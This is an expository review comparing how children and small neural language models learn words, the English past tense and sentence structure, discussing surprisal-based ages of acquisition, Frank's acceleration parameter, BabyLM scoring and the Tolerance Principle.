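Researchers usually study when a model learns particular words by saving checkpoints during a single training run and testing each one. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen did this in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, the first large study of the question. They tested four models, each at about 200 points in a run of a million steps, with more of the tests early on.

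Once a model begins its second pass through the training text, later checkpoints reflect more practice but no new sentences. In the 10-million-word BabyLM track, a model that uses the full corpus finishes its first pass at the tenth of its 19 checkpoints, so the last nine show the effect of repetition.

To avoid this problem, Frank also trained separate models on different amounts of text. He drew 18 nested samples from 24 million words of CHILDES conversations, the smallest with half a million words, and trained ten models on each from different random starting parameters. Each of the 180 models made 20 passes through its sample, and he scored it after the pass at which it best predicted unseen text. Any improvement from one sample size to the next therefore comes from additional language. But every model starts from scratch, so none builds on what a model trained on less text learned, whereas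 a child builds on what it already knows. Both types of sequence gave the same result.

### From a surprisal curve to an age of acquisition

For children, researchers plot the share who say a word at each age, fit an S-shaped curve and read off the age at which it crosses 50%. A model has no first word, so Chang and Bergen worked from surprisal:

1. For each word, they collected up to 512 places where it occurs in text that the model had not trained on.
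2. At each checkpoint, they averaged the model's surprisal at the word over those places.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages, which generally fall as training goes on.
4. They set a cutoff halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model ever reached for that word.
5. The training step at which the curve crosses the cutoff, on a logarithmic scale, is the word's age of acquisition.

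Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. A random guess then has a surprisal of log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits. If the model eventually lowers the surprisal of "walk" to 5 bits, the cutoff for "walk" is 10 bits, a probability of 1 in 1,024. If it lowers the surprisal of "the" to 1 bit, the cutoff for "the" is 8 bits, or 1 in 256.

Each model is judged against its own best performance on a word. Chang and Bergen liken that performance to an adult's understanding of the word, but a model that never predicts a word well still "acquires" it on the way to its poor final score. The age of acquisition for children also describes a population rather than a single learner. A child has to pronounce the word and have a reason to use it, whereas a model only has to predict it in other people's sentences.

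### Models follow word frequency and children mostly do not

Chang and Bergen studied 611 of the 651 words on the CDI, leaving out those that their models split into pieces. GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, predicted each word from the text before it. BERT and a bidirectional LSTM also used the text after it. All four trained on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. They trained for a million steps of 128 sentence pairs, which is about five passes through the corpus, or roughly four billion tokens. That is over 200 times Chang and Bergen's estimate for a child's first four years. They offer the models as examples of what a learner can get from the statistics of text alone, and do not claim to simulate a child.

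They then asked which properties of a word predict when a learner acquires it. The table gives the effect of each property after controlling for the others, except that the percentages are for frequency alone.

| Property of the word | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Frequent words earlier; explains 1% of the variation | Frequent words earlier; explains 91–94% of the variation |
| Concreteness | Concrete words earlier | No effect |
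| Number of letters | Short words earlier | Long words earlier |
| Length of the sentences it occurs in | Words in longer sentences later | The same, except in the LSTM |
| Word class | Nouns first, function words last | Nouns and function words after verbs and adjectives in GPT-2 and the LSTM; no effect in the other two |

Together, the five properties explain 92% to 95% of the variation in the models and 43% in children. Sorting the CDI words by frequency would predict a model's order of learning almost perfectly but would be nearly useless for children, partly because they hear words like "the" and "of" constantly but say them late.

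The effect of word length is odd, because the models never see how long a word is. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words are harder for models to predict because they tend to have more meanings, while children find short words easier to pick out and pronounce. The result for nouns matters more for theories of acquisition. If sentence patterns made nouns easy to learn, models should learn them early too. GPT-2 and the LSTM did not, so Chang and Bergen conclude that sentence patterns cannot explain why English-speaking children learn nouns first. They think it more likely that nouns come early because many name objects a child can see and touch.

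That conclusion assumes that the patterns in books resemble the patterns in speech to children. Sentences in the models' training text averaged 15 words, against 4.5 in the CHILDES recordings, and the frequencies of the CDI words in the two corpora correlated at only 0.78. A noun in "Where's the ball?" may be much easier to learn from context than the same noun in a novel. To rule this out, researchers had to repeat the comparison with models trained on conversation with children.

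### Nine measures of knowing a word

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared word learning in children and in models and questioned the use of surprisal to measure it. Measuring surprisal only where a word occurs does not test whether the model has learned where the word doesn't belong. A model that gave "milk" a high probability at every point in every sentence would have low surprisal for "milk" after "a glass of", but it would not have learned how people use the word.

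They therefore measured each model's predictions for a word in three sets of contexts: those where the word occurs, those where it does not, and both together. They calculated three scores for each set, nine in all. The first is the word's average surprisal over contexts from real text. The second averages over the same contexts but weights each by the probability the model assigns to it. The third is the distance between the model's probability for the word and the probability given by Llama 3.1, a much larger model used as a stand-in for the true probability.

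The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on three corpora: 29 million tokens of CHILDES, the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, and about 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. They counted a word as learned once its score had nearly stopped changing, because some of the nine measures rise and fall during training and a halfway cutoff would not work.

For about 300 CDI words, none of the nine measures in any of the three corpora had a correlation with children's ages of acquisition stronger than 0.31, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Frequency was again the best predictor of most of the models' scores. By itself, it explained 61% of the variation in the surprisal measure for models trained on the largest corpus, but only 0.4% of the variation in children's ages of acquisition. The best single predictor for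 children was concreteness, at 26%. The models tended to learn abstract words before concrete ones, probably in large part because the abstract words on the checklist are also more frequent.

Models trained on CHILDES, a corpus of speech to children, were no more like children than the other models, and by some measures the BabyLM corpus gave the best match. The largest corpus is about twenty times the size of the smallest, so Ficarra and colleagues could not separate the effect of a corpus's content from the effect of its size.

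Noisy measurements can also produce a weak correlation. Most of the nine measures agreed poorly with one another, and with strict criteria up to half of the words never settled in the CHILDES models. But noise does not account for the surprisal result, because frequency predicts the ages derived from surprisal too well for them to be mostly noise. Those ages still bear almost no relation to children's ages.

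Surprisal may still help predict when children learn words. Ficarra and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Portelance and colleagues in which surprisal from fully trained models improved these predictions. Portelance and colleagues treated surprisal as a property of each word, like its frequency, and did not claim that the models learned words when children do. However, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) found in *Baby Scale* that surprisal from models trained on recordings of children's daily lives predicted ages of acquisition no better than frequency did.

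### How children's learning speeds up

A model could learn words in the same order as children but at a different pace. Frank studied the pace of word learning in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Their parents had filled in a CDI vocabulary checklist at least three times. Repeated checklists are essential because a large vocabulary at one age could mean that a child has always learned efficiently or that their learning has recently sped up.

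He started from the idea that a child accumulates evidence for each word as a bucket collects drops, and says the word when the bucket is full. The probability that child i says word j depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The child's ability grows with age t, in months:

θᵢ(t) = ξᵢ + κᵢ · log(t / a₀) + log H

Here a₀ is a reference age of 18 months and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365. ξ is the child's learning efficiency at the reference age, and κ (kappa) describes how quickly learning speeds up. The logarithms are natural.

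The meaning of κ is clearest from the odds of saying a word, P/(1 − P), which equal e^(θ − δ). Substituting the formula for θ gives

odds = H · e^(ξ − δ) · (t / a₀)^κ

Only the last factor changes with age. When a child's age doubles, the odds of saying any given word are multiplied by 2^κ, which is 2 if κ = 1 and 2,048 if κ = 11. If a child has a 1% chance of saying a word at 12 months, the chance at 24 months is 2% if κ = 1 and 95% if κ = 11.

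Frank calls the case κ = 1 a pure accumulator. Because children hear speech at a roughly constant rate, their evidence for a word then grows in proportion to the words they have heard, and an hour of talk adds the same amount of evidence at any age. If κ is above 1, an hour of talk adds more evidence as the child gets older. Taken literally, κ = 11 means that an hour at 24 months adds 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much evidence as an hour at 12 months.

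The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. In all five datasets, the full model fitted the checklists better than versions that left out acceleration, differences between children in efficiency, or differences between children in acceleration. Frank also tested prediction, using earlier checklists to predict the final one for 371 Norwegian children who had at least six. With five earlier checklists, a model with a shared rate of acceleration did better than a pure accumulator for 92% of the children. Giving each child a separate rate did not improve the predictions, because a handful of checklists is too few to estimate it.

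Frank also estimated how often a child has heard each word by the age at which half of children say it. Within each class of words, such as nouns or verbs, children had heard the later-learned ones fewer times by that age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a single trip to the zoo. The pure accumulator cannot reproduce the ages in the checklists. When Frank fitted one, the ages it predicted ranged from 5 months to 21 years.

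### The same number for language models

Frank estimated a comparable κ for a model from Chang and Bergen's S-shaped curves. A model's surprisal at a word falls during training. The ratio of the fall so far to the fall still to come grows in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power κ, just as a child's odds grow with age.

In the earlier example, the surprisal of "walk" falls from 15 bits to 5. At 10 bits, the drop so far equals the drop remaining. If κ is 1, doubling the text makes the ratio between them 2 to 1 and lowers the surprisal to about 8.3 bits. If κ were 11, the same doubling would lower it almost to 5.

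Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of CHILDES, roughly what a child hears in three years. The models' values of κ clustered around 1, both for checkpoints within a run and for separate models trained on progressively larger samples. The four models in Chang and Bergen's study had similar values, despite their different designs and much larger corpus.

Frank had estimated κ child by child for the children but word by word for the models, so he also applied the models' method to the children. For each word, he fitted the same curve to the share of children who did not yet say it at each age.

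| Learners | Number of children | κ from each child's checklists | κ by the models' method (median word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 models trained on CHILDES | – | – | 1.2 |

Averaging over early and late learners flattens the curve, which lowers the children's figures in the last column. Frank simulated this effect and corrected for it, which raised the estimates to between 10.4 and 13.8. Even without the correction, children's values are at least five times the models'.

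He made a further comparison using what he calls proportional return: the share of what is left to learn that a learner gains from a given proportional increase in experience. A language model's average surprisal, L, usually falls as a power of the number of words in its training text, D:

L(D) = E + B · D^(−β)

E is the part of the surprisal that no amount of text can remove, because people's word choices are never fully predictable, and B and β are constants. The proportional return is the rate at which L falls as log D grows, divided by the removable part, L − E:

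−(dL / d log D) / (L − E) = β

For Frank's models, β was about 0.32, so each doubling of the text removes 1 − 2^(−0.32), or about 20%, of the removable surprisal, whether from 1 million words to 2 million or from 12 million to 24 million. For children, he replaced L with the average of −log P over the words on the checklist and found that the proportional return rises with age.

A rising proportional return is weak evidence of acceleration on its own, because the rise partly follows from the formulas. A power law has a constant proportional return by definition. Frank points out that a learner whose odds follow his equation has a rising return even when κ is 1, though the return can then never exceed 1. The evidence for acceleration is that children's returns rise well above 1, which again depends on their high values of κ.

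### Why children might speed up

One possibility is that children learn words faster as their minds mature. Memory, learning and processing speed all improve greatly in the first three years, so an older child may need to hear a word fewer times to learn it. Frank and colleagues found that the improvement in children's word recognition with age is closely related to the growth of their vocabulary. A child who recognises "the dog is chasing" quickly has more time to work out the unfamiliar word that follows. Knowing more words could also make each one easier to recognise.

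Children may also get better at learning words. They tend to assume that a new word names the object they can't yet name. They can use grammar to guess whether a word is a noun or a verb, and they consider what the speaker probably means. Each of these strategies works better for a child who knows more words. However, in an earlier simulation that Frank discusses, Mitchell and McMurray found that when known words make new ones easier to learn, the timing of vocabulary growth changes, but this alone does not make growth accelerate. If they are right, a larger vocabulary is not enough to produce acceleration, and the strategies themselves must improve.

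Internationally adopted preschoolers, such as those Snedeker and colleagues studied, could help separate the two explanations, because they have an older child's memory but know none of the new language's words. But they have already learned one language, so some of their strategies may carry over.

Frank doubts that changes in the amount or order of the speech children hear explain the acceleration. The amount they hear per hour hardly changes over these years, parents don't usually adjust their language closely to the child's level, and giving models simpler text first has not improved them. He leaves open whether richer conversation with caregivers contributes.

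Standard language models have no equivalent of a maturing brain, and small ones show little sign of learning to learn. Large models can pick up a new word or task from a few examples in a prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models cannot do this reliably. They cite evidence that the parts of a network that support this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. These parts find and continue patterns from earlier in the text. At Frank's average rate, a child would need centuries to hear that much language. Researchers have had some success training models specifically to learn words from a few examples, so a network can acquire the skill, but not from ordinary training on a child-sized corpus.

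### How much the comparison can bear

Between one and three, children become better at pronouncing words and more willing to talk, and Frank acknowledges that the checklists do not separate these changes from knowledge of words. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from changes in speaking.

The value of κ also depends on when one starts counting. Frank counts from birth, although infants start to recognise words only months later. If useful learning began at nine months, an 18-month-old would have been learning for half as long, and κ at that age would halve to between five and seven, which is still well above 1.

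A more serious difficulty is that a child either says a word or doesn't, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. Suppose a child needs about 50 useful encounters with a word before saying it, and these encounters come at random but at a constant average rate. This child's learning never speeds up, yet the chance of having had 50 encounters rises from 10% to 90% while the child's age increases by a factor of only about 1.4, which gives a κ of about 12 on Frank's scale. A high κ could therefore come from learning that speeds up with age or from a child needing many encounters with a word before saying it.

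Frank allowed some words to have steeper curves than others, and κ stayed between 11.6 and 15.3. This rules out differences between words as the cause, but not a steepness that all words share, which has the same effect in the formula as acceleration. His counts of how often children hear a word before saying it are better evidence, because they suggest that children need fewer encounters to learn later words. But the CDI lists only words that toddlers commonly say. A rare word is on the list only if children can learn it from few encounters, so this selection could produce some of the pattern.

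Researchers could also test the models on a yes-or-no measure, such as when a model first uses each word correctly in its own sentences. If κ stayed near 1, the contrast with children would be much more convincing. They could also test children's understanding directly instead of relying on parents. Frank calls for better measures of vocabulary and clearer ways of linking children's behaviour to models'. He also notes that his evidence comes from fitting and comparing statistical models, not from an experiment that changes a possible cause. For now, the claim that children speed up fits the data well, but the thousandfold difference between an hour at one and an hour at two follows from the equation and has not been measured.

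### How the BabyLM Challenge scores word learning

In the first round of the challenge, the optional word-learning test used a model's surprisal to predict the ages at which children learn words, and reported the average error in months. Warstadt and colleagues list six entries with errors between 2.05 and 2.07 months, and none beat the baseline's 2.04. All of these errors fall within about one day of each other, so the test could hardly distinguish the models.

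In 2025 the organisers replaced it with a version of Chang and Bergen's method. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the program measures each word's surprisal in a sample of web pages at successive checkpoints, fits an S-shaped curve and derives an age of acquisition. The score is the correlation between these ages and children's, and it counts towards the ranking for human likeness. The organisers hid this test, among others, until shortly before the deadline. The winner for human likeness in the 10-million-word track, a model called MoEP, owed much of its score to this test. A small model can therefore do well on it, though one high score is little evidence of why.

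Results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* reports scores for eight models, none above zero. The organisers' GPT-2 baseline scored −11.58 after training on 100 million words and −12.15 after 10 million, on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match. A negative score means the model tended to learn late the words that children learn early, as one would expect from a model that learns frequent words, such as function words, first. Five of the models scored exactly 0.00. A real correlation is very unlikely to be exactly zero, so the scoring program probably could not derive ages of acquisition for those models.

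The checkpoint schedule makes the test less sensitive than it could be. At Frank's average rate, a child's total goes from 10 million to 20 million words between about 18 and 36 months, when most of the words on the CDI enter children's speech. The schedule has no checkpoint between those two totals, so the program has to estimate the most relevant part of the curve from the points on either side.

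A correlation also compares only when words are learned relative to one another, not how much text the model needed. A model that learned words in the same order as children but needed fifty times as much language could still have a perfect correlation.

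## The English past tense: a rule learned from a few hundred verbs

In Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' main example, a neural network learned to add "-ed" from over 3,000 verbs, whereas children learn to do so by about age three, when they know around 300 verbs. The past tense suits this comparison because researchers have counted children's errors in detail and have been training networks on it since 1986. But the network's builders never trained it on fewer verbs, so their result doesn't show how many it needed.

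### What children do

Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but about 180 do not. Young children sometimes treat irregular verbs as regular and say "comed" or "breaked", an error called overregularisation. Marcus (1996) points out in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that parents almost never talk like this, so children cannot simply be imitating them.

The main count of these errors is *Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992), which covers 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the spontaneous speech of 83 children. Half of the children overregularised less than 2.5% of the time. Children made their first error after a long period of using irregular forms correctly, at about the age when they began to mark regular verbs reliably instead of saying things like "Yesterday I walk". The errors then continued at a low rate into the school years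 and affected most irregular verbs. Psychologists call this course U-shaped because accuracy starts high, drops and recovers, though at 2.5% the drop is shallow.

*More overregularizations after all* (2000) disputes how shallow the dip in children's accuracy is. It reports substantial periods of overregularisation in three children, Abe, Adam and Sarah, between the ages of two and five. It also shows that a child's overall error rate would usually be low even if the child treated "comed" as a real alternative to "came". Suppose that 900 of a child's 1,000 irregular past forms come from very common verbs such as "go", with 1% errors, and 100 come from rarer verbs, with 16% errors. The overall rate is (9 + 16) / 1,000 = 2.5%, far below the rate for the rarer verbs.

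Marcus and colleagues explain the errors with two mechanisms. Children store irregular forms in memory and have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. Retrieving "came" blocks the rule, so children say "comed" when they fail to retrieve it. This fits their finding that children make fewer errors on the irregular verbs their parents use most. Children also make fewer errors on irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs, but they don't make more errors on those that sound like regular verbs, as one would expect if they store irregular verbs by sound and apply the regular rule regardless of sound.

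### Networks that learn the past tense

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on 506 English verbs, 98 of them irregular, to turn verb stems into past tenses without giving it any rules. The network represented each word as an unordered set of three-sound sequences, so it could not distinguish two words of the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"). *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reviews this work and the criticism that followed.

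In a 1988 rebuttal, Pinker and Alan Prince estimated that the network gave the right past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. It also produced blends such as "ated", which children rarely say, and irregular forms of regular verbs, such as "pang" for "pinged". Rumelhart and McClelland had obtained a U-shaped curve by training the network first on irregular verbs and then on a large number of regular ones. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the mix of verbs children hear does not change in this way.

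Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation in which one network reads the stem sound by sound and another produces the past tense. Of their 4,039 verbs, 168 were irregular. They trained the model on a random 80%, or about 3,230 verbs. After 100 passes through these verbs, it was right on about 99% of the regular verbs it had not seen. All its errors on irregular verbs were overregularisations, such as "throwed". It also wrongly changed the vowels of a few regular verbs, giving "thun" for "thinned", for example.

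Kirov and Cotterell found no overall U-shaped curve, but individual verbs did oscillate. The network gave "clinged" after five training passes, "clung" after eleven and "clinged" again after fourteen before it settled on "clung". Some researchers have described a similar back-and-forth in children's errors on individual verbs. Kirov and Cotterell do not present the network as a stand-in for a child.

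They did claim that it behaved like adults on invented verbs. In an earlier experiment, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked people for the past tense of verbs such as "rife" and "scride" and recorded how often each answer came up. The network's probabilities correlated at 0.48 with how often people gave regular answers and at 0.45 with how often they gave irregular ones. Albright and Hayes's rule-based program reached 0.35 and 0.36.

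Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, repeated the test with 20 networks of the same design, which differed in their random starting values and in which of two similar verb lists they trained on. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular answers and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so the single network in the original study had scored unusually well by chance. Even when Corkery and colleagues treated 50 networks as 50 participants and pooled their answers, the older program fitted the human data best on six of eight measures.

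The networks also learned verbs in a different order from children. They learned regular verbs very quickly and irregular ones slowly. After ten passes through the training data, their answers on invented verbs were closer to people's than at the end of training, but they got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. Children use irregular forms correctly for a long time before they make their first error.

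Models trained on children's input still make errors that children rarely make. In *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, Kodner and Khalifa (2022) ran a competition in which teams trained inflection systems on verbs and nouns from speech to children. They report that all the systems overregularised as children do, but also gave irregular forms to regular words and produced some nonsense. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) criticises modern networks in general for the same errors, and for depending too much on frequency and not going through the temporary setbacks seen in children.

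### Did the network need 3,000 verbs?

The figures of 300 and 3,000 verbs measure different things. The 300 are the verbs a three-year-old knows, and the child has certainly heard others. The 3,000 are all the verbs that Kirov and Cotterell supplied to their model. They paired each verb with its past tense, whereas a child has to work out that "walked" belongs with "walk".

The proportion of irregular verbs matters too. Only 4% of Kirov and Cotterell's verbs were irregular. Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, collected the past-tense verbs that the parents of eight children used in recordings. Of the 411 different verbs, 69 (17%) were irregular. A child therefore has to find the rule in a set of verbs with about four times the proportion of exceptions.

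Ma and Gao trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on the same dictionary of verbs, and varied how many regular verbs each training pass included. The table shows the results for the simplest version of their model.

| Regular verbs per pass | Irregular verbs per pass | Share irregular | Unseen regular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 129 | 73% | 58.7% |
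| 129 | 129 | 50% | 72.7% |
| 283 | 129 | 31% | 77.0% |
| Full list (about 3,800, less a validation set) | Full list (162, less a validation set) | 4% | 97.0% |

The network did much worse with 283 regular verbs than with the full list, but this does not show that it needs thousands of verbs, because Ma and Gao drew a new sample of regular verbs for every pass. Over 100 passes, even the smallest condition involved 48 × 100 = 4,800 draws, more than the number of regular verbs available, so the network was probably trained on most of them at least once. The experiment therefore changed the proportion of irregular verbs much more than the size of the vocabulary. The three small conditions also did not match a child's mixture of verbs, because at least 31% of the verbs in each were irregular.

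Ma and Gao found that the number of different verbs matters more than how often each one occurs. When they repeated the irregular verbs according to their frequency in English, 92% of the training examples were irregular, yet the network still got 95.7% of unseen regular verbs right. Much research on people supports the same conclusion. On invented verbs, though, the models' agreement with human answers varied from one version to another, and Ma and Gao concluded that the transformer might not be a good cognitive model.

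The network therefore needed at most ten times as many verbs. The difference in the order of learning is better evidence that networks of this kind do not learn as children do, and it does not depend on counting verbs.

### The Tolerance Principle

Charles Yang proposed in 2016 that children decide whether a rule is worth having by counting its exceptions. In the terms he uses, a rule is productive if the learner applies it to new words. A rule that covers N words, of which e are exceptions, is productive if

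e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both N and e count different words, however often each occurs. Yang calls this the Tolerance Principle. For 300 verbs the limit is 300 / 5.70 = 52.6, so the "-ed" rule survives 52 irregular verbs but not 53. For 3,000 verbs it is 3,000 / 8.01 = 374.7, or 374 verbs, which is about twice the number of irregular verbs in the language.

The formula comes from an argument about speed. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) gives its basic form: children choose whichever arrangement lets them reach a word's form sooner on average. Suppose a speaker without a rule stores all N past tenses in a list, with the most frequent first, and searches it from the top. If the verb at rank r is used in proportion to 1/r, the average search takes N / H(N) steps, where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is a little more than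 ln N. A speaker with a rule checks the e exceptions first and applies the rule if the verb is not among them. An exception then takes e / H(e) steps on average and a regular verb takes e steps, which gives

average steps with a rule = (e/N) · e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) · e

With 300 verbs and 52 exceptions, using the rule takes about 45 steps, against 48 without it, so the rule saves time. With 56 exceptions, it no longer does. The formula N / ln N, where N is the number of verbs, approximates the number of exceptions at which the rule stops saving time, but gives a slightly lower limit.

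Under the principle, the share of exceptions a rule can have falls as the vocabulary grows, from 22% for 100 verbs to 17.5% for 300 and 12.5% for 3,000. A small vocabulary therefore makes a rule easier to learn. The principle also predicts when overregularisation can begin. A child who knows 100 verbs, 30 of them irregular, is over the limit of 21 exceptions, so the child memorises every past tense and says "came". If the child later knows 300 verbs, 50 of them irregular, the exceptions are within the limit of 52, so the rule becomes productive and "comed" becomes possible. Marcus and colleagues observed the same order, with correct forms before overregularised ones.

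### Checking the principle against verbs and learners

The next table applies the formula to the verb lists already described.

| Verbs | N | Irregular | Limit, N / ln N | Is "-ed" productive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of eight children | 411 | 69 | 68.3 | No, by one verb |
| Rumelhart and McClelland's list | 506 | 98 | 81.3 | No |
| Ma and Gao's 283 regular verbs plus 129 irregular | 412 | 129 | 68.4 | No |
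| Kirov and Cotterell's list | 4,039 | 168 | 486.4 | Yes |

The parents' verbs fall almost exactly on the boundary. Counting just one verb like "dream", which can take a regular or an irregular past tense, as regular would reverse the result. Using the average number of steps instead of the approximation would also reverse it, because the limit is then 72. The 411 verbs also come from eight families, whereas the principle applies to the verbs that one child has learned. The result is consistent with Yang's idea but too close to the boundary to confirm it.

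Rumelhart and McClelland's list is a harder case for the principle. It has 17 more irregular verbs than the formula allows, and it still exceeds the limit when the limit is calculated exactly. The most common English verbs are disproportionately irregular, so a child who learned verbs strictly in order of frequency could know more than 500 without a productive "-ed". A defender of the principle can correctly reply that children's first verbs are not the most common ones in adult text, but then anyone testing the prediction has to count each child's own verbs.

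The most direct support comes from experiments with infants. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, describe experiments in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, some of which followed a rule for reordering words. Under the Tolerance Principle, a rule that applies to 16 sentences can have at most 5.77 exceptions. Infants learned the rule with 5 exceptions but not with 6. They did about as well with 5 exceptions as with none, as expected if a rule is either productive or not.

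Other evidence fits Yang's account less well. Friedman and colleagues cite experiments with invented languages in which children aged five to seven followed the principle, but adults used each form in proportion to how often they had heard it. In a 2025 experiment with adults, the number of different words and their frequency both mattered. Albright and Hayes found that people's willingness to add "-ed" to an invented verb depends on which real verbs it resembles, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that is either on or off. Marcus and colleagues found no connection between overregularisation and growth in the number or proportion of regular verbs in a child's vocabulary. Yang's account is compatible with this finding if the proportion matters only when the child first crosses the limit, but the crossing should then be visible in individual children's records.

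Kirov and Cotterell note a narrower limitation. The principle predicts whether a given rule will generalise but doesn't explain how the learner came up with the rule. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) fills part of that gap with a program that proposes rules from the data. When a rule has too many exceptions, the program divides the words into smaller groups and tries again.

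Friedman and colleagues then tested whether a small language model follows the principle. They trained BabyBERTa from scratch on sentences of invented words. Each sentence gave three words and then repeated them in a new order set by the rule. With four passes through the data, the model learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even without exceptions. With ten passes, it began to learn from 2,000 sentences. It often succeeded with more exceptions than the formula's limit, and in six tests its accuracy did not drop significantly at the limit. Repeating the same sentences helped, although under the principle it should not.

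The model needed more than a hundred times as many sentences as the infants, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the infants had already been listening to language for 14 months and the model began with random parameters. The absence of a sharp drop at the limit is more informative, because it suggests that the model's preference for the rule weakens gradually as exceptions accumulate, as one would expect of a network that learns by adjusting probabilities.

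### A test that would settle the comparison

Researchers could find out whether a model learns the past tense as children do by fixing its verbs at a child's level and following it from there:

1. Take the verbs from recordings of one child's input, in the order in which the child starts using them. Begin with about 100 and add more up to 300 or 400, keeping the real share of irregular verbs. Use the same verbs in every pass.
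2. Train at least 20 copies from different random starting values, since a single network can land anywhere in the range that Corkery and colleagues found.
3. After each addition, test the copies on invented verbs. An inflection network can produce the past tense directly. For a language model, researchers can compare the probabilities of "Yesterday she rifed" and "Yesterday she rofe".
4. Record the errors on real irregular verbs, one verb at a time. A childlike model would get these verbs right at first and begin to say "comed" at about the point where it marks regular verbs reliably. Its errors would stay at a few per cent and fall mostly on verbs that are rare in the input. It would hardly ever say "pang" for "pinged".
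5. Train further copies on 300 verbs with 40, 52, 53 and 65 exceptions. The Tolerance Principle predicts a sudden loss of the rule between the second and the third, and a gradual learner would show a slope across all four.

Limiting the training data to 300 verbs takes more work for a language model, because even a few million words of conversation contain many more. Researchers would have to remove sentences with other verbs, which would also remove evidence about the rest of the language. An inflection network's training data is easier to control, but the network gets the stems and past tenses already paired.

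The English past tense is also an easy test. Beser (2021) observes in *Falling Through the Gaps* that most English verbs are regular, so a learner that always followed the majority would look as if it had learned the rule. German nouns have five plural endings, none of which covers enough nouns for the rest to count as exceptions. Ma and Gao cite a study in which networks overused the most frequent German ending on invented nouns and did not match German speakers, so the German plural can expose a learner that would pass on the English past tense.

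## Sentence structure: the order in which children and models learn it

The past tense is a single ending, but to compare how children and models learn sentence structure, researchers need to test both on several constructions, and such data are scarce. In the most direct comparison so far, models learned three constructions in the same order as children, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Work on one construction, the English yes/no question, gives a clearer result. Children learn to form complex questions between the ages of about three and six, whereas small networks do no better at them after training on 50 million words than after 10 million.

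### Forty-eight models and 54 children

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from scratch on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. The copies differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested each copy on 96 probes, which are sets of sentence pairs, mostly from BLiMP and Zorro. They ranked the probes by how many steps a model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy on each.

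By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the probes. They learned these probes in largely similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.743 between the rankings of any two models. The models began improving on hard constructions before they had mastered the easier ones. Accuracy on early, middle and late probes rose from the start at different speeds, and 95% of the tests showed improvement within the first 300 steps.

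The data on children came from a 2021 study in which Naama Friedmann and colleagues recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children, aged 18 months to almost six years, at home. They collected an average of about 151 utterances per child and counted a construction as learned if it occurred at all in the child's recording. They sorted 11 constructions into three stages. Evanson and colleagues could match only one construction from each stage to a test for the models.

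| Stage | What the children said | What the models had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with the subject before the verb | Agreement between subject and verb in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" | Agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses | Agreement across a relative clause |

With a pass mark of 55%, 46 of the 48 models learned the three items in the children's order. Evanson and colleagues calculated the probability of this by chance as (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶, because three items can come in six orders. They treated the models as independent, but all of them were trained on the same text and most learned in the same order. If networks of this kind share a single order, the probability that it matches the children's by chance is one in six.

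The match also depends on how one defines learning. By the 90% measure, agreement in simple sentences was among the last things the models learned, and a long-distance question with a "wh" word was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect the measure is at fault. A model whose final accuracy on a probe is 95% must reach 85.5% to count as having learned it, but if its final accuracy is 56%, it needs only 50.4%, which it can reach through a small fluctuation around chance.

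The models also did not master the structure that the stage-three probe is meant to test. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will get "the cat of the ladies is hungry" wrong but "the cat of the lady is hungry" right. When the researchers scored the two kinds of sentence separately, the models never rose above chance on the misleading kind, like the first example, at stage three and barely reached chance at stage two. A much larger GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text instead of 181 megabytes, got more than 75% of the misleading sentences right. The small models also favoured plural verbs early in training, and they lost this bias only in simple sentences.

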